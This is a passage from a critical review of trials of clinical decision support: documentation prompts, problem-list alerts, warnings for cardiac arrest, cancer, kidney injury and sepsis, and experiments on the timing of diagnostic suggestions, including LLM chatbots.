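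Kwan and colleagues suspect that designers often choose a prompt because it is easy to install. Their example is a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. The doctor who sees it is worried that a very sick patient will get worse, not about the long-term risk of resistant bacteria, and a reminder of the rules does not address that worry.

### A form that doctors rarely opened

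The Smart Form was designed to avoid interrupting doctors. It replaced the blank visit note for patients with coronary artery disease or diabetes. As the doctor wrote, it displayed relevant results, prompted for missing items such as smoking status, and suggested orders that the doctor could place from the same screen. *Effects of Documentation-Based Decision Support on Chronic Disease Management* (2010) randomised 239 primary care doctors in ten Massachusetts practices to the Smart Form or usual care for nine months. These doctors saw 7,009 eligible patients.

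Doctors who had the form used it for 5.6% of those patients and at 3.6% of visits, despite training in the clinics, personal emails every month or two and a series of tips. They had to choose the form each time they began a note, and they were reluctant to change their habits for a minority of their patients. Several said that with a patient every 12 minutes they had no time to learn a new system.

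The main outcome was the share of "deficiencies" in care that doctors addressed within 30 days of a visit, which was 11.4% in the Smart Form group and 10.1% in the control group (odds ratio 1.14, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.28). When doctors used the form, they addressed 17.0%, compared with 10.6% at all other visits. The researchers acknowledge that doctors may have opened the form when they had already decided to address these problems, so the second comparison could overstate its effect.

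In the first comparison, the groups differed by 1.3 points, but an extra 6.4 points at the 3.6% of visits where the form was used would raise the group's average by only about 0.2 points. Most of the difference must have come from visits at which nobody opened the form. The training and emails may have made doctors more attentive to these conditions generally, or the groups may have differed a little from the start.

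A deficiency could be a blood pressure that was missing from the record or too high, so the outcome mixes level one with level three. The largest gains were in documentation. Where the record lacked an up-to-date blood pressure, doctors who used the form supplied one 75.0% of the time, compared with 27.1% otherwise. Some treatment decisions also improved at those visits, such as prescribing drugs that prevent clots. But by the end of the study, patients in the two groups had made the same progress towards their management goals.

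### Prompts to complete the problem list

The problem list is the part of the record that names a patient's continuing conditions. Clinicians often leave it incomplete, but other software depends on it. For example, a reminder for people with heart failure won't appear if heart failure is not on the list. Wright, Pang and colleagues (2012), in *Improving completeness of electronic problem lists through clinical decision support*, wrote rules that infer missing conditions from the rest of the record. They randomised 28 clinical areas within 11 clinics, and half received an alert that suggested adding the missing problem. Clinicians accepted 41.1% of 17,043 alerts, and the odds of documenting a study problem were 3.4 times as high in the areas with the alert.

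In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in four American health systems, with rules for 12 diseases of the heart, lungs and blood. This time they randomised individual clinicians, and they ran the alert without showing it to the control group to identify comparable patients.

Clinicians who saw the alerts had 288,832 opportunities to add a problem and did so 63,777 times, or 22.1%. Clinicians in the control group added the missing problem unprompted in 2.3% of cases. Allowing for differences before the trial, the alert group added 4.6 times as many problems as the control group. High cholesterol and related disorders accounted for more than half of the accepted suggestions.

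At one of the four systems, Mass General Brigham in Boston, the researchers also checked whether care improved. They used standard American quality measures, such as whether patients with a history of stroke were taking cholesterol-lowering drugs and whether patients with high blood pressure had it under control. No measure differed significantly between the groups after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Blood pressure was under control in 62.0% of hypertensive patients in the alert group and 62.9% in the control group.

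Those two figures come from more than 16,000 patients, and a rough confidence interval that ignores clustering excludes an improvement of more than about 0.6 points. But most clinicians did not accept the alert. Across the whole trial, it added hypertension to the problem lists of only about 16 more patients in every 100. If the same was true in Boston, an average benefit of up to four points per newly listed patient could have gone undetected. The result is good evidence that the alert did little for patients overall, but weaker evidence that a complete problem list has no benefit.

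It does cast doubt on earlier studies that suggested a greater benefit. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues cite one in which patients with heart failure were more likely to receive the recommended drugs if heart failure was on their problem list, and another in which clinicians who used problem lists scored 3.3 to 9.6 points higher on groups of quality measures. Those studies were observational, and clinicians who keep tidy lists may also be more careful in other ways.

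The way the rules work suggests another reason why care didn't change. They infer a missing condition from test results, drugs, diagnosis codes and procedures already in the record. In the group's earlier work, for example, a raised blood sugar in a patient who took metformin, a diabetes drug, led to an alert if diabetes was not on the problem list. In cases like this, a clinician has presumably already diagnosed the disease and begun to treat it, so accepting the alert requires no new thought about the patient. An alert for a raised heart failure marker could be different, since it might draw attention to a disease that nobody has noticed. The trial did not separate the two situations, and the researchers did not check whether the problems that clinicians added were correct. The trial found a large effect at level one and no detectable effect at level three or four.

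Alerts may not be the most effective way to complete the list. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues mention a separate study in which junior doctors were paid $1.45 per chart to confirm which patients on a computer-generated list had lost their spleen. This worked at least twice as well as an alert during the visit.

### Prompts that serve coding and billing

Some prompts exist mainly because a health system needs certain words in the record. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues give the example of a quality measure for eye screening in diabetes, which may count only patients with diabetes on their problem list. Patients whose diagnosis is missing from the list are left out, whatever care they receive. Payment can depend on such measures. In the Smart Form trial, the gap that doctors addressed most often was an out-of-date blood test for long-term sugar control, which was part of the health system's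 pay-for-performance contract.

Payment can also depend directly on the diagnoses in the record. An American hospital often receives more for a stay if its doctors have documented a complicating condition such as malnutrition. When the note is unclear, coding staff send the doctor a request for clarification, called a query. A tool for documenting malnutrition, described in JAMIA Open in 2025, cut these queries by 63%. Fewer queries save time for doctors and coders, and a clear diagnosis may help the next clinician who reads the note. But the number of queries measures how well the record meets coders' needs, which is level one, and it could fall without any change in how patients are fed.

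Kwan and colleagues excluded support for billing and coding from their review, so its average of 7.1 points for documentation comes from prompts with at least a nominal clinical purpose. But one prompt can serve both billing and clinical care, and someone other than a clinician can answer it. The Smart Form was very popular at one practice that had declined to join its trial. A medical assistant there used the form to fill every documentation gap, so the doctors didn't have to answer its prompts. The practice then drew up a register of its diabetic patients from the completed records and used it to manage those who were missing their goals.

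## Trials of automatic warnings for serious illness

Most of the prompts in those trials concerned patients with a known condition and an agreed standard of care. Warnings of possible serious illness are meant to make clinicians notice dangers they might otherwise miss, which is harder. Researchers have run large randomised trials of such warnings for cardiac arrest, cancer, acute kidney injury and sepsis. Of the four trials below with reported results, only the sepsis trial showed a benefit, and that result depends heavily on a statistical adjustment.

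### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognize the cardiac arrest from what the caller says and then talk the caller through chest compressions. In Copenhagen, software also analyzed the calls, estimating the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from the conversation so far. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the software could display a conspicuous warning on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the warning, but if they accepted it, the protocol was to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

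Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomised calls that machine-learning software flagged as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the warning in half of these calls, while the software ran without alerting them in the other half. The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests, excluding false alarms and calls where someone had already started resuscitation. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the warning and 90.5% without it (p = 0.15). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points worse with the warning to 7 points better. Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

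On its own, the software detected 85.0% of all 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the trial, it flagged arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them. Yet in 22 of the 318 calls with a correct warning on the screen, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest, which is a clear example of under-reliance on the software.

The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the software, since 82% of its warnings in that group were false. If they had acted on every warning, they would have caught all 54 cardiac arrests that the two groups missed, and the service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, but only a 2.7% rise in such dispatches. The extra dispatches may well be worthwhile, because cardiac arrest kills within minutes.

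The trial also had less room to show a benefit than its designers expected. They planned for a gain of 10 points, but unaided dispatchers missed only 9.5% of the arrests that the software flagged. These dispatchers missed 22.5% of arrests overall, so they and the software seem to have tended to miss the same arrests. The worked example of the 1,000 patients assumed independent misses, an assumption that apparently did not hold in this trial.

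The trial could not have detected one possible harm, which is that dispatchers might have begun to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, and the trial included only calls that the software flagged.

### Cancer warnings in general practice

GPs have more time to detect cancer, but its symptoms are less specific, because most patients with a cough or tiredness have something else. The English ERICA trial tests electronic risk assessment tools for six cancers: lung, colorectal, oesophago-gastric, bladder, kidney and ovarian. According to the trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), the tools combine coded symptoms with routine blood results, and a prompt appears when the patient's risk of any one cancer reaches 2%. A recruitment notice from the ERICA study (2022)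 gives a minimum age of 40. The prompt interrupts the consultation to warn of possible cancer. The GP decides whether to investigate or refer, and can also open a symptom checker to add symptoms and recalculate the risk.

At that threshold, even a perfectly calibrated tool will flag about 49 people without cancer for every one who has it. Like the fixed rule in the back pain visit, the tools use only what the GP has asked about and coded.

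The team planned to randomise 530 practices to the tools or usual care and compare the share of the six cancers that doctors found at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is likely. They hoped for an increase of 4–5%. They will also count six other cancers that the tools do not cover, to see whether the prompts make GPs more alert in general. If GPs with the tools find these cancers later than GPs without the tools, that could be a sign of offloading.

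ERICA's main result does not seem to have been published yet. The registry lists the trial as completed, with publication intended for December 2025, but Abel (2026), in *Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog*, wrote in October that the Exeter group was still trialling the tools in GP record systems. Survival figures will matter as well as stage at diagnosis, because finding more slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone would also raise the share of cancers found early.

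Future Health Today, an Australian system, looks for abnormal blood tests instead of symptoms. Each night its software searched patient records for recent signs of anaemia or iron deficiency, a raised platelet count, or raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA), any of which can point to an undiagnosed cancer. When a flagged patient visited, the GP saw a recommendation, such as repeating the test, ordering a colonoscopy or referring the patient to a specialist. Practices could also use an audit tool to list everyone the software had flagged.

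*Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* (Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 practices that had the cancer module with 19 that had a module on kidney disease. Among 7,555 flagged patients, 76.0% in the cancer-module practices received the recommended follow-up within 12 months, compared with 70.0% in the others. The difference was 2.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 7.9) after adjusting for clustering, practice size and local deprivation. It was 5.3 points (0.1 to 10.4) after also adjusting for further differences, such as patients' age and sex, but the odds ratio from that analysis was still compatible with no effect.

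Chima and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. The control practices were already at 70%, perhaps because practices that volunteer for quality-improvement work are better than most, or because blood tests are easy to get in Australia. The trial also ran through the COVID-19 lockdowns in Victoria, and three to nine people attended each teaching session that came with the software. The trial can rule out a large effect in practices like these, but not a small one.

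The trial also defined follow-up rather broadly, counting a repeat blood test or a record of a relevant symptom. Recording a symptom may be a change at level one only, but leaving out these records barely changed the estimate. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 26 patients in the cancer-module group and 30 in the control group, far too few to show whether anyone benefited.

An earlier American trial, which Chima and colleagues cite, had a better result. An electronic trigger for abnormal findings significantly shortened the time to diagnosis of colorectal and prostate cancer. One of these findings was a positive test for blood in the stool. A doctor who orders that test has probably already thought of cancer, so the trigger may have worked mainly by catching missed follow-up rather than by suggesting a diagnosis the doctor hadn't considered.

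### Kidney injury alerts in six American hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It causes no symptoms of its own, and doctors often miss it. A routine blood test can reveal it by measuring creatinine, a waste product. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert for the condition in 6,030 inpatients.

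The alert was triggered when a patient's creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times the lowest value of the previous week. A pop-up then appeared whenever anyone with authority to place orders opened the patient's record. Once that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, they did not see the pop-up again for 48 hours. It reached a median of seven clinicians per patient. It included an option to add the condition to the problem list and a link to a set of low-risk tests, but no advice specific to the patient.

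Clinicians evidently read the alert. By the end of the stay, they had documented kidney injury in 70.0% of patients with the alert and 63.0% of those without, and they ordered slightly more urine tests and intravenous fluids for the alert group. But outcomes did not improve. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the control group had worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death (relative risk 1.02, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.13).

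At the two non-teaching hospitals, which contributed 765 patients, 15.6% of patients with the alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without it (relative risk 1.82, 95% interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, but the difference could be due to chance (relative risk 0.89, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.06).

It is hard to judge how seriously to take this finding. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they chose the split between teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. Someone who tries several ways of dividing six hospitals has a fair chance of finding one that looks dramatic. On the other hand, the difference in deaths between the two kinds of hospital would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison (p = 0.001). Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced the relative risk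 to 1.58 but did not remove the excess risk. The death rate without alerts also matched the 8.6% at the same hospitals two years earlier, so the control group had not simply had unusually few deaths.

Nobody has found a mechanism for the deaths. The team checked whether extra fluids, drug exposures, kidney consultations, the type of clinician or the number of other alerts could explain them, and none did. They suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important problems or led them to act unnecessarily, and that the larger hospitals may have had safeguards that caught the resulting mistakes. They call the finding hypothesis-generating, which seems right, but it still undermines the ethics boards' assumption, when they waived consent, that an informational pop-up could do little harm.

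*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that weaker study designs have given more favourable results. Seven of ten non-randomised trials of kidney alerts reported better outcomes for patients, whereas the randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts, although kidney injury progressed less often and patients received more dialysis.

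### Sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying antibiotics and fluids makes death more likely. The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert on ordinary hospital wards. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the alert worked. The software gave one point each for systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, a breathing rate of 22 or more, and any reduction in alertness. Two points within 12 hours set off the alert.

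This alert was harder to ignore than the one in Copenhagen. A pop-up prompted the bedside nurse to tell the medical team and document that a doctor had received the message. The charge nurse got an audible notification on a mobile device. When a doctor opened the record, another pop-up prompted them to assess the patient and record whether the clinical picture fitted sepsis. It reappeared each time a doctor opened the record until one on the patient's team answered yes or no. Managers had a dashboard showing how often and how quickly staff on each ward responded, and they received reports every two weeks.

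SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design. The alert initially ran on all the wards but was hidden from staff. Every two or three months, the researchers made it visible on another five wards, in random order, until every ward had it. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, gives the results for 60,055 admissions. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without them. After adjustment, the alert appeared to reduce the risk of death by 15% (relative risk 0.85, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.93).

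The two comparisons disagree because of timing. In a stepped-wedge trial, patients who receive the intervention are admitted later on average, which here meant later in the pandemic. In the alert group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% of the controls, and more had weakened immune systems, so some adjustment is clearly necessary. The model implies that about 3.7% of the alert group would have died without the alert. If its estimate of how much the pandemic raised the risk of death is wrong, its estimate of the alert's benefit is wrong too.

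The size of the benefit is also hard to explain by what clinicians did differently. The reported number needed to screen of 206 patients to prevent one death implies that about 143 deaths were prevented in the alert group. Among the 4,299 patients in that group who set off an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of similar patients in the control group, and 80.8% started new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72.2%. That is roughly 330 extra patients given fluids and 370 given antibiotics. Even if these were all different people, the alert would have prevented one death for every five extra patients treated, which is a remarkably large benefit for either treatment. Some of the benefit could have come from earlier treatment of patients who would have been treated anyway, which these counts do not capture. The alert probably did some good,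 but the true effect may well be smaller than 15%.

The alert may also have caused harm. After adjustment, patients in the alert group had higher odds of an emergency resuscitation call (odds ratio 1.24), of starting dialysis or similar treatment (1.20) and of catching *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. All three intervals exclude 1, but the one for resuscitation calls only narrowly. However, the adjusted risk of needing drugs to maintain blood pressure was 14% lower in the alert group, although the unadjusted percentages were almost the same (2.9% with the alert and 2.8% without).

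### Why one warning might work and another fail

The four trials with results don't fully fit any of the three common explanations, which are that a warning works if it tells the clinician what to do, if the illness is treatable, or if false alarms are rare.

| Warning | Action it called for | Can that action help the patient? | False alarms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | Send an ambulance and a doctor | Yes, within minutes | 82% of warnings | No clear change in recognition |
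| Cancer (Future Health Today) | Specific tests or referral | Yes, if there is a cancer to find | Over 99% had no relevant cancer diagnosis within the trial | No clear change in follow-up |
| Kidney injury | None specific to the patient | No proven treatment | Almost none | No change in outcome, and more deaths at two hospitals |
| Sepsis | Assess the patient and record a verdict | Yes, if early | Unclear | Fewer deaths after adjustment |

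A clear next action is evidently not enough, because the Copenhagen warning had the clearest instruction of the four, though it may still help when other things are equal. Wilson's team later tested a more specific kidney alert, for patients taking drugs that could worsen the injury. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians in this trial of more than 5,000 patients stopped significantly more of these drugs, and that outcomes improved in one subgroup. The first alert had barely changed the use of such drugs. Comparing the two kidney alerts is more informative than comparing a kidney alert with one for telephone calls, but the second trial included only patients who were taking a drug that could be stopped.

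Whether the condition can be treated explains more of the difference between the trials' results. Sepsis can be treated, but the first kidney alert was for a condition that Wilson and colleagues say has no proven remedy. Even when a treatment exists, a warning can help patients only if their clinician acts differently because of it, and few dispatchers in Copenhagen did.

The kidney trial is evidence against the idea that accuracy matters most. Its alert was correct by definition, apart from laboratory errors in 11 patients, yet it had no benefit. False alarms are a plausible reason why dispatchers ignored correct warnings, but Blomberg and colleagues did not vary the false alarm rate, and they also blame the limited training they gave the dispatchers.

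Two other differences seem at least as important. One is how much the clinicians were missing to begin with. Unaided dispatchers missed so few of the flagged arrests that even perfect compliance would have produced only a modest gain. The Australian GPs had more room to improve, since 30% of flagged patients in the control practices did not get the recommended follow-up, but this was far less than the trial's designers had assumed. Chima and colleagues therefore suggest that future tools target problems with poorer follow-up, particularly symptoms. The second difference is whether anybody notices when a clinician ignores the message. In SCREEN, nurses and doctors had to answer to each other and to their managers, and Kwan and colleagues found somewhat larger effects for prompts that demand a reason for not complying. In that sense SCREEN tested a way of running a ward as much as a warning,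 and a hospital that installed only the pop-up could not count on the same result.

Four trials cannot separate this many explanations. A trial that kept the trigger fixed and varied what followed could separate them much better. For instance, the Copenhagen service could have sent the ambulance automatically in half the flagged calls and left the dispatcher to decide in the rest.

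## Experiments comparing questions, suggestions and answers

With simulated patients, researchers know the right diagnosis and can keep the case fixed while changing only the message. Several experiments have used this to test whether it helps more to ask clinicians to think again or to tell them what to consider, and whether the message should come before or after they form a view. As in the tests of reflection, many participants read a finished case and could not go back to the patient.

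### Asking for alternatives or supplying them

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, compared the two kinds of message directly. They gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated emergency patients who were short of breath. For each patient, students could choose from 30 tests, which included the history, before giving a diagnosis. A control group received no further instructions. A second group was told to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. A third group received the same instruction plus a list of 17 possible diagnoses. For half of the patients, the list left out the correct diagnosis, and the students knew this could happen.

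| | Control | Asked for alternatives | Asked, and given a list with the right diagnosis | Asked, and given a list without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Right diagnosis among those written down | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Tests chosen, out of 30 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Minutes per case | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |

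Simply asking students to list alternative diagnoses made little difference. After adjustment for case difficulty, they did 4 percentage points better than the control group (95% interval −5 to 14). Giving students a list that contained the right diagnosis added 23 points (11 to 34). Students given a list that left it out may have done slightly worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Both lists raised students' confidence by about 10 points, even though the incomplete list did not make them more accurate.

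The students who had to list alternatives wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%, so they thought of it and rejected it in about one case in six. A prompt that only encourages people to think of more possibilities won't correct this mistake.

Based on the averages in the table, a list of diagnoses does better than a bare request for alternatives if it contains the right diagnosis in more than about 31% of cases. The true threshold could be quite different, because each average comes from a small group.

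None of the messages changed how many tests the students chose or how relevant those tests were. But choosing a test carried no penalty, and the control group already chose 24 of the 30, so there was little room for an increase. There would be more room with a GP who has ten minutes per patient and leaves far more questions unasked.

Kämmer and colleagues compared a general request with a specific list, so their result doesn't show that questions don't work. The specific list worked better, as earlier research on checklists would suggest. A fairer test of questions against statements would compare "Has he had new difficulty passing urine?" with "Consider cauda equina syndrome", because both give the same hint.

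Even specific checklists have had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, includes two Canadian studies in which a checklist improved diagnosis in cardiology and another study in which a symptom checklist did no better than usual care. According to *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, clinicians at every level of expertise made fewer errors when they checked a decision they had already made, both in reading heart tracings and in examining heart valves. But in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, a checklist did not significantly help primary care paediatricians spot dangerous abnormalities in children's heart tracings. The paper suggests that they lacked the specialist knowledge to use it.

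### Before or after the history

If clinicians settle on a diagnosis too early, a suggestion should work best before they ask any questions. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues tested this in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014). In their study, 297 GPs each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The GPs read a short introduction and then asked for whatever information they wanted, while a researcher on the telephone selected the answers.

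One group had no help. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before they could ask any questions, and it stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out. For example, a GP who had not checked whether the chest wall was tender would still see costochondritis, an inflammation of the rib cartilage. She could then ask more questions or change her diagnosis. The late list is the condition most like a tool that checks a finished note.

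GPs were right in 69% of cases with early suggestions, 65% with late ones and 63% with none. Compared with no suggestions, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with early suggestions (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66) and 1.10 times as high with late ones (0.88 to 1.37). This is reasonable evidence that early suggestions help, but weaker evidence that they help more than late ones, because the intervals around 69% and 65% overlap. The full list of suggestions always contained the right diagnosis, which no real system could guarantee.

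The GPs who saw the early list did not ask for noticeably more information or take noticeably longer. They may have asked different questions, or interpreted the same answers differently, but the experiment measured only how much information they asked for and how long they took.

The team then built the early list into a working record system. In Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, 34 London GPs saw actors playing patients in ten-minute appointments. Each GP saw six patients without the tool and, on a later day, six others with it. They diagnosed 49.5% of cases correctly without the tool and 58.3% with it, and their management was appropriate in 59.3% and 66.2% of cases, respectively. With the tool, they did not order significantly more tests or have significantly longer consultations.

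The session with the tool always came second, so the GPs might have improved through practice alone. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement from the first patient to the sixth within either session. But in the first session, the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10% with each patient (95% interval −6% to 28%). If that trend were real and had continued, six patients' worth of practice would have multiplied the odds by about 1.8, more than the 1.4 that the researchers attribute to the tool. The 2014 experiment is better evidence about accuracy because it randomised GPs.

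The 2017 study is more useful as evidence about records. GPs entered an average of 12.35 coded symptoms and signs per consultation with the tool, compared with 1.64 without it. In *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*, Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021) also counted the free text in the notes. The increase was then much smaller, from 12.2 items to 15.7, because GPs had mostly coded what they would otherwise have typed as free text.

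About two thirds of the extra items had not been linked to the final diagnosis by independent GPs, which is consistent with the tool leading GPs to explore other possibilities. But GPs may simply have recorded more of what they would have asked anyway. The tool let them click on a suggested diagnosis and tick its symptoms as present or absent. It also encouraged them to record during the consultation, whereas most had previously waited until the end. Researchers can't use the notes to tell more complete recording, a change at level one, from a change at level two.

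### A result in the other direction

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) found in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* that the support worked better when used late. Their 190 participants, a mix of medical students, doctors in training and practising doctors, worked through 16 written cases with Isabel, a program that turns a few typed symptoms into a list of diagnoses. Half used it when they knew only the patient's main complaint and basic details such as age, and half used it after reading the whole case.

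By the end, the right diagnosis was on 25% of lists from the group that used Isabel early and 30% of lists from the group that used it late, a difference of 5 points (95% interval 1 to 8). The late group had reached 21% before using Isabel. Practising doctors seem to have gained nothing from early use, since those in the early group finished at 25%, the same level that practising doctors in the late group had reached before using Isabel.

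In the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, the team predicted that early use would bring the largest improvements, but in the published paper they hypothesized that late use would improve accuracy more.

Differences in design could explain why the two teams disagree. One of the main reasons to give a suggestion early is that it can lead clinicians to ask better questions, but Sibbald's participants received the whole history whatever they did. Isabel also had less information to use early on. Sibbald and colleagues gave credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on a participant's list, so participants who used Isabel late could improve their scores by copying one of its entries. Kostopoulou's GPs had to commit to one diagnosis.

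Late suggestions can also lead clinicians to drop good ideas. In an earlier experiment with Isabel, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, participants added at least one important diagnosis to their list in 94 of 751 cases after consulting the program. In 44 cases, they also dropped an important test they had planned.

### A chatbot that criticises the doctor's answer

With chatbots, clinicians could get a reply to their reasoning instead of a list, but at first this helped them little. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them consult an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, while the LLM alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who worked without it.

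One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use the LLM. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore instructed a customised version of GPT-4 to follow a set procedure. It had to diagnose the case itself, set out where its answer agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, criticise both answers and invite discussion. The researchers randomly assigned 70 American doctors either to see the LLM's opinion before giving their own or to answer first and revise after seeing it. The cases were of the same type as Goh's, and blinded doctors marked the answers for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

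Doctors averaged 85% when the LLM went first and 82% when it went second. The comparison score of 75% for doctors without AI was the average of the second group's first answers, not the score of a separate group. That group's gain of 6.8 points (95% interval 4.0 to 9.6) therefore includes any benefit from looking at the case again, and a second look has sometimes helped as much as structured reflection. A third group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look.

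It is also unclear how much the criticism contributed. The LLM's first answers scored 87%, so a doctor who copied them would have done at least as well as the average doctor in either group. Of the 43 doctors who answered first, 14 gave the LLM only the case and their answers, yet all 14 changed something. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group's scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Accuracy improved, but the scores would look much the same whether the doctors had rethought the case or accepted the LLM's view.

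The order mattered little for the total score, where the LLM-first group was 3.0 points ahead (interval −1.7 to 7.6). That group was 8.9 points ahead (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, but the groups were level on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Using the LLM first seems to have increased its influence on what doctors decided without improving how they weighed the evidence.

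| Study | Measure | No suggestions | Suggestions first | Clinician's answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kostopoulou and colleagues (2014) | Single diagnosis correct | 63% | 69% | 65% |
| Sibbald and colleagues | Right diagnosis on the final list | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| Everett and colleagues | Average score for diagnosis and reasoning | 75% | 85% | 82% |

In all three experiments both orders did at least slightly better than no suggestions, and neither order was consistently the better one.

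Everett and colleagues noticed another problem with letting the clinician go first. They had told the LLM to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards what the doctor had written. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines this effect directly. The researchers gave models difficult published cases with a clinician's correct or mistaken diagnosis, and checked whether the model's final diagnosis moved towards it. As the title indicates, clinicians' input can make a model's recommendations better or worse.

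This matters for any checker that reads a finished note. The GP's note on the man with back pain includes "Impression: mechanical back pain", and a model influenced by it is less likely to generate prompts that challenge it. One remedy would be to withhold the impression until the model has listed the missing information.

### Prompts while the patient is talking

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used a setup closer to a real visit in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM, which answered only what the doctor asked. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, a second system listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform, all of which the doctor could ignore. In the other 120, the doctor had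 no help, not even reference books.

The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the tool and 74.6% with it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the figures were 47.8% and 57.0%, and that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the tool lasted 35 seconds longer on average, an increase of 10.7%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

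This is one of the few experiments in which a suggested question could lead a doctor to new information. But the screen showed suggested questions and diagnoses together, so the improvement could have come entirely from the list of diagnoses. Adjusting for the length of the consultation hardly changed the result, which weakly suggests that longer questioning was not the cause. The experiment measured diagnoses, time and satisfaction, but not what the doctors asked. Researchers could use the existing transcripts to check how often doctors asked a suggested question and whether the answer changed their diagnosis. Testing a version of the tool that showed only questions would be better still.

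The tool appeared to help most with difficult cases. Accuracy with the tool was 43.9 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points lower in the easiest quarter. This fits the theory that reflection helps with hard cases, but the analysis is partly circular. The researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors without the tool got wrong, and each case had only about three consultations without the tool. If three doctors happened to miss an ordinary case, it counted as hard, and their failures then became the baseline for measuring the tool's benefit. The researchers treat these results as exploratory.

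The tool also ran in shadow mode during the consultations without help, which strengthens the design. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and doctors who could not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Much of the agreement therefore came from doctors and software making the same mistake independently, rather than from automation bias. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so the display may have misled some doctors, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

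Both this tool and the one that Everett and colleagues tested used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. More accurate suggestions would probably raise the doctors' scores, but that would not necessarily mean the doctors asked more questions or thought harder.

### Statements that make clinicians question themselves

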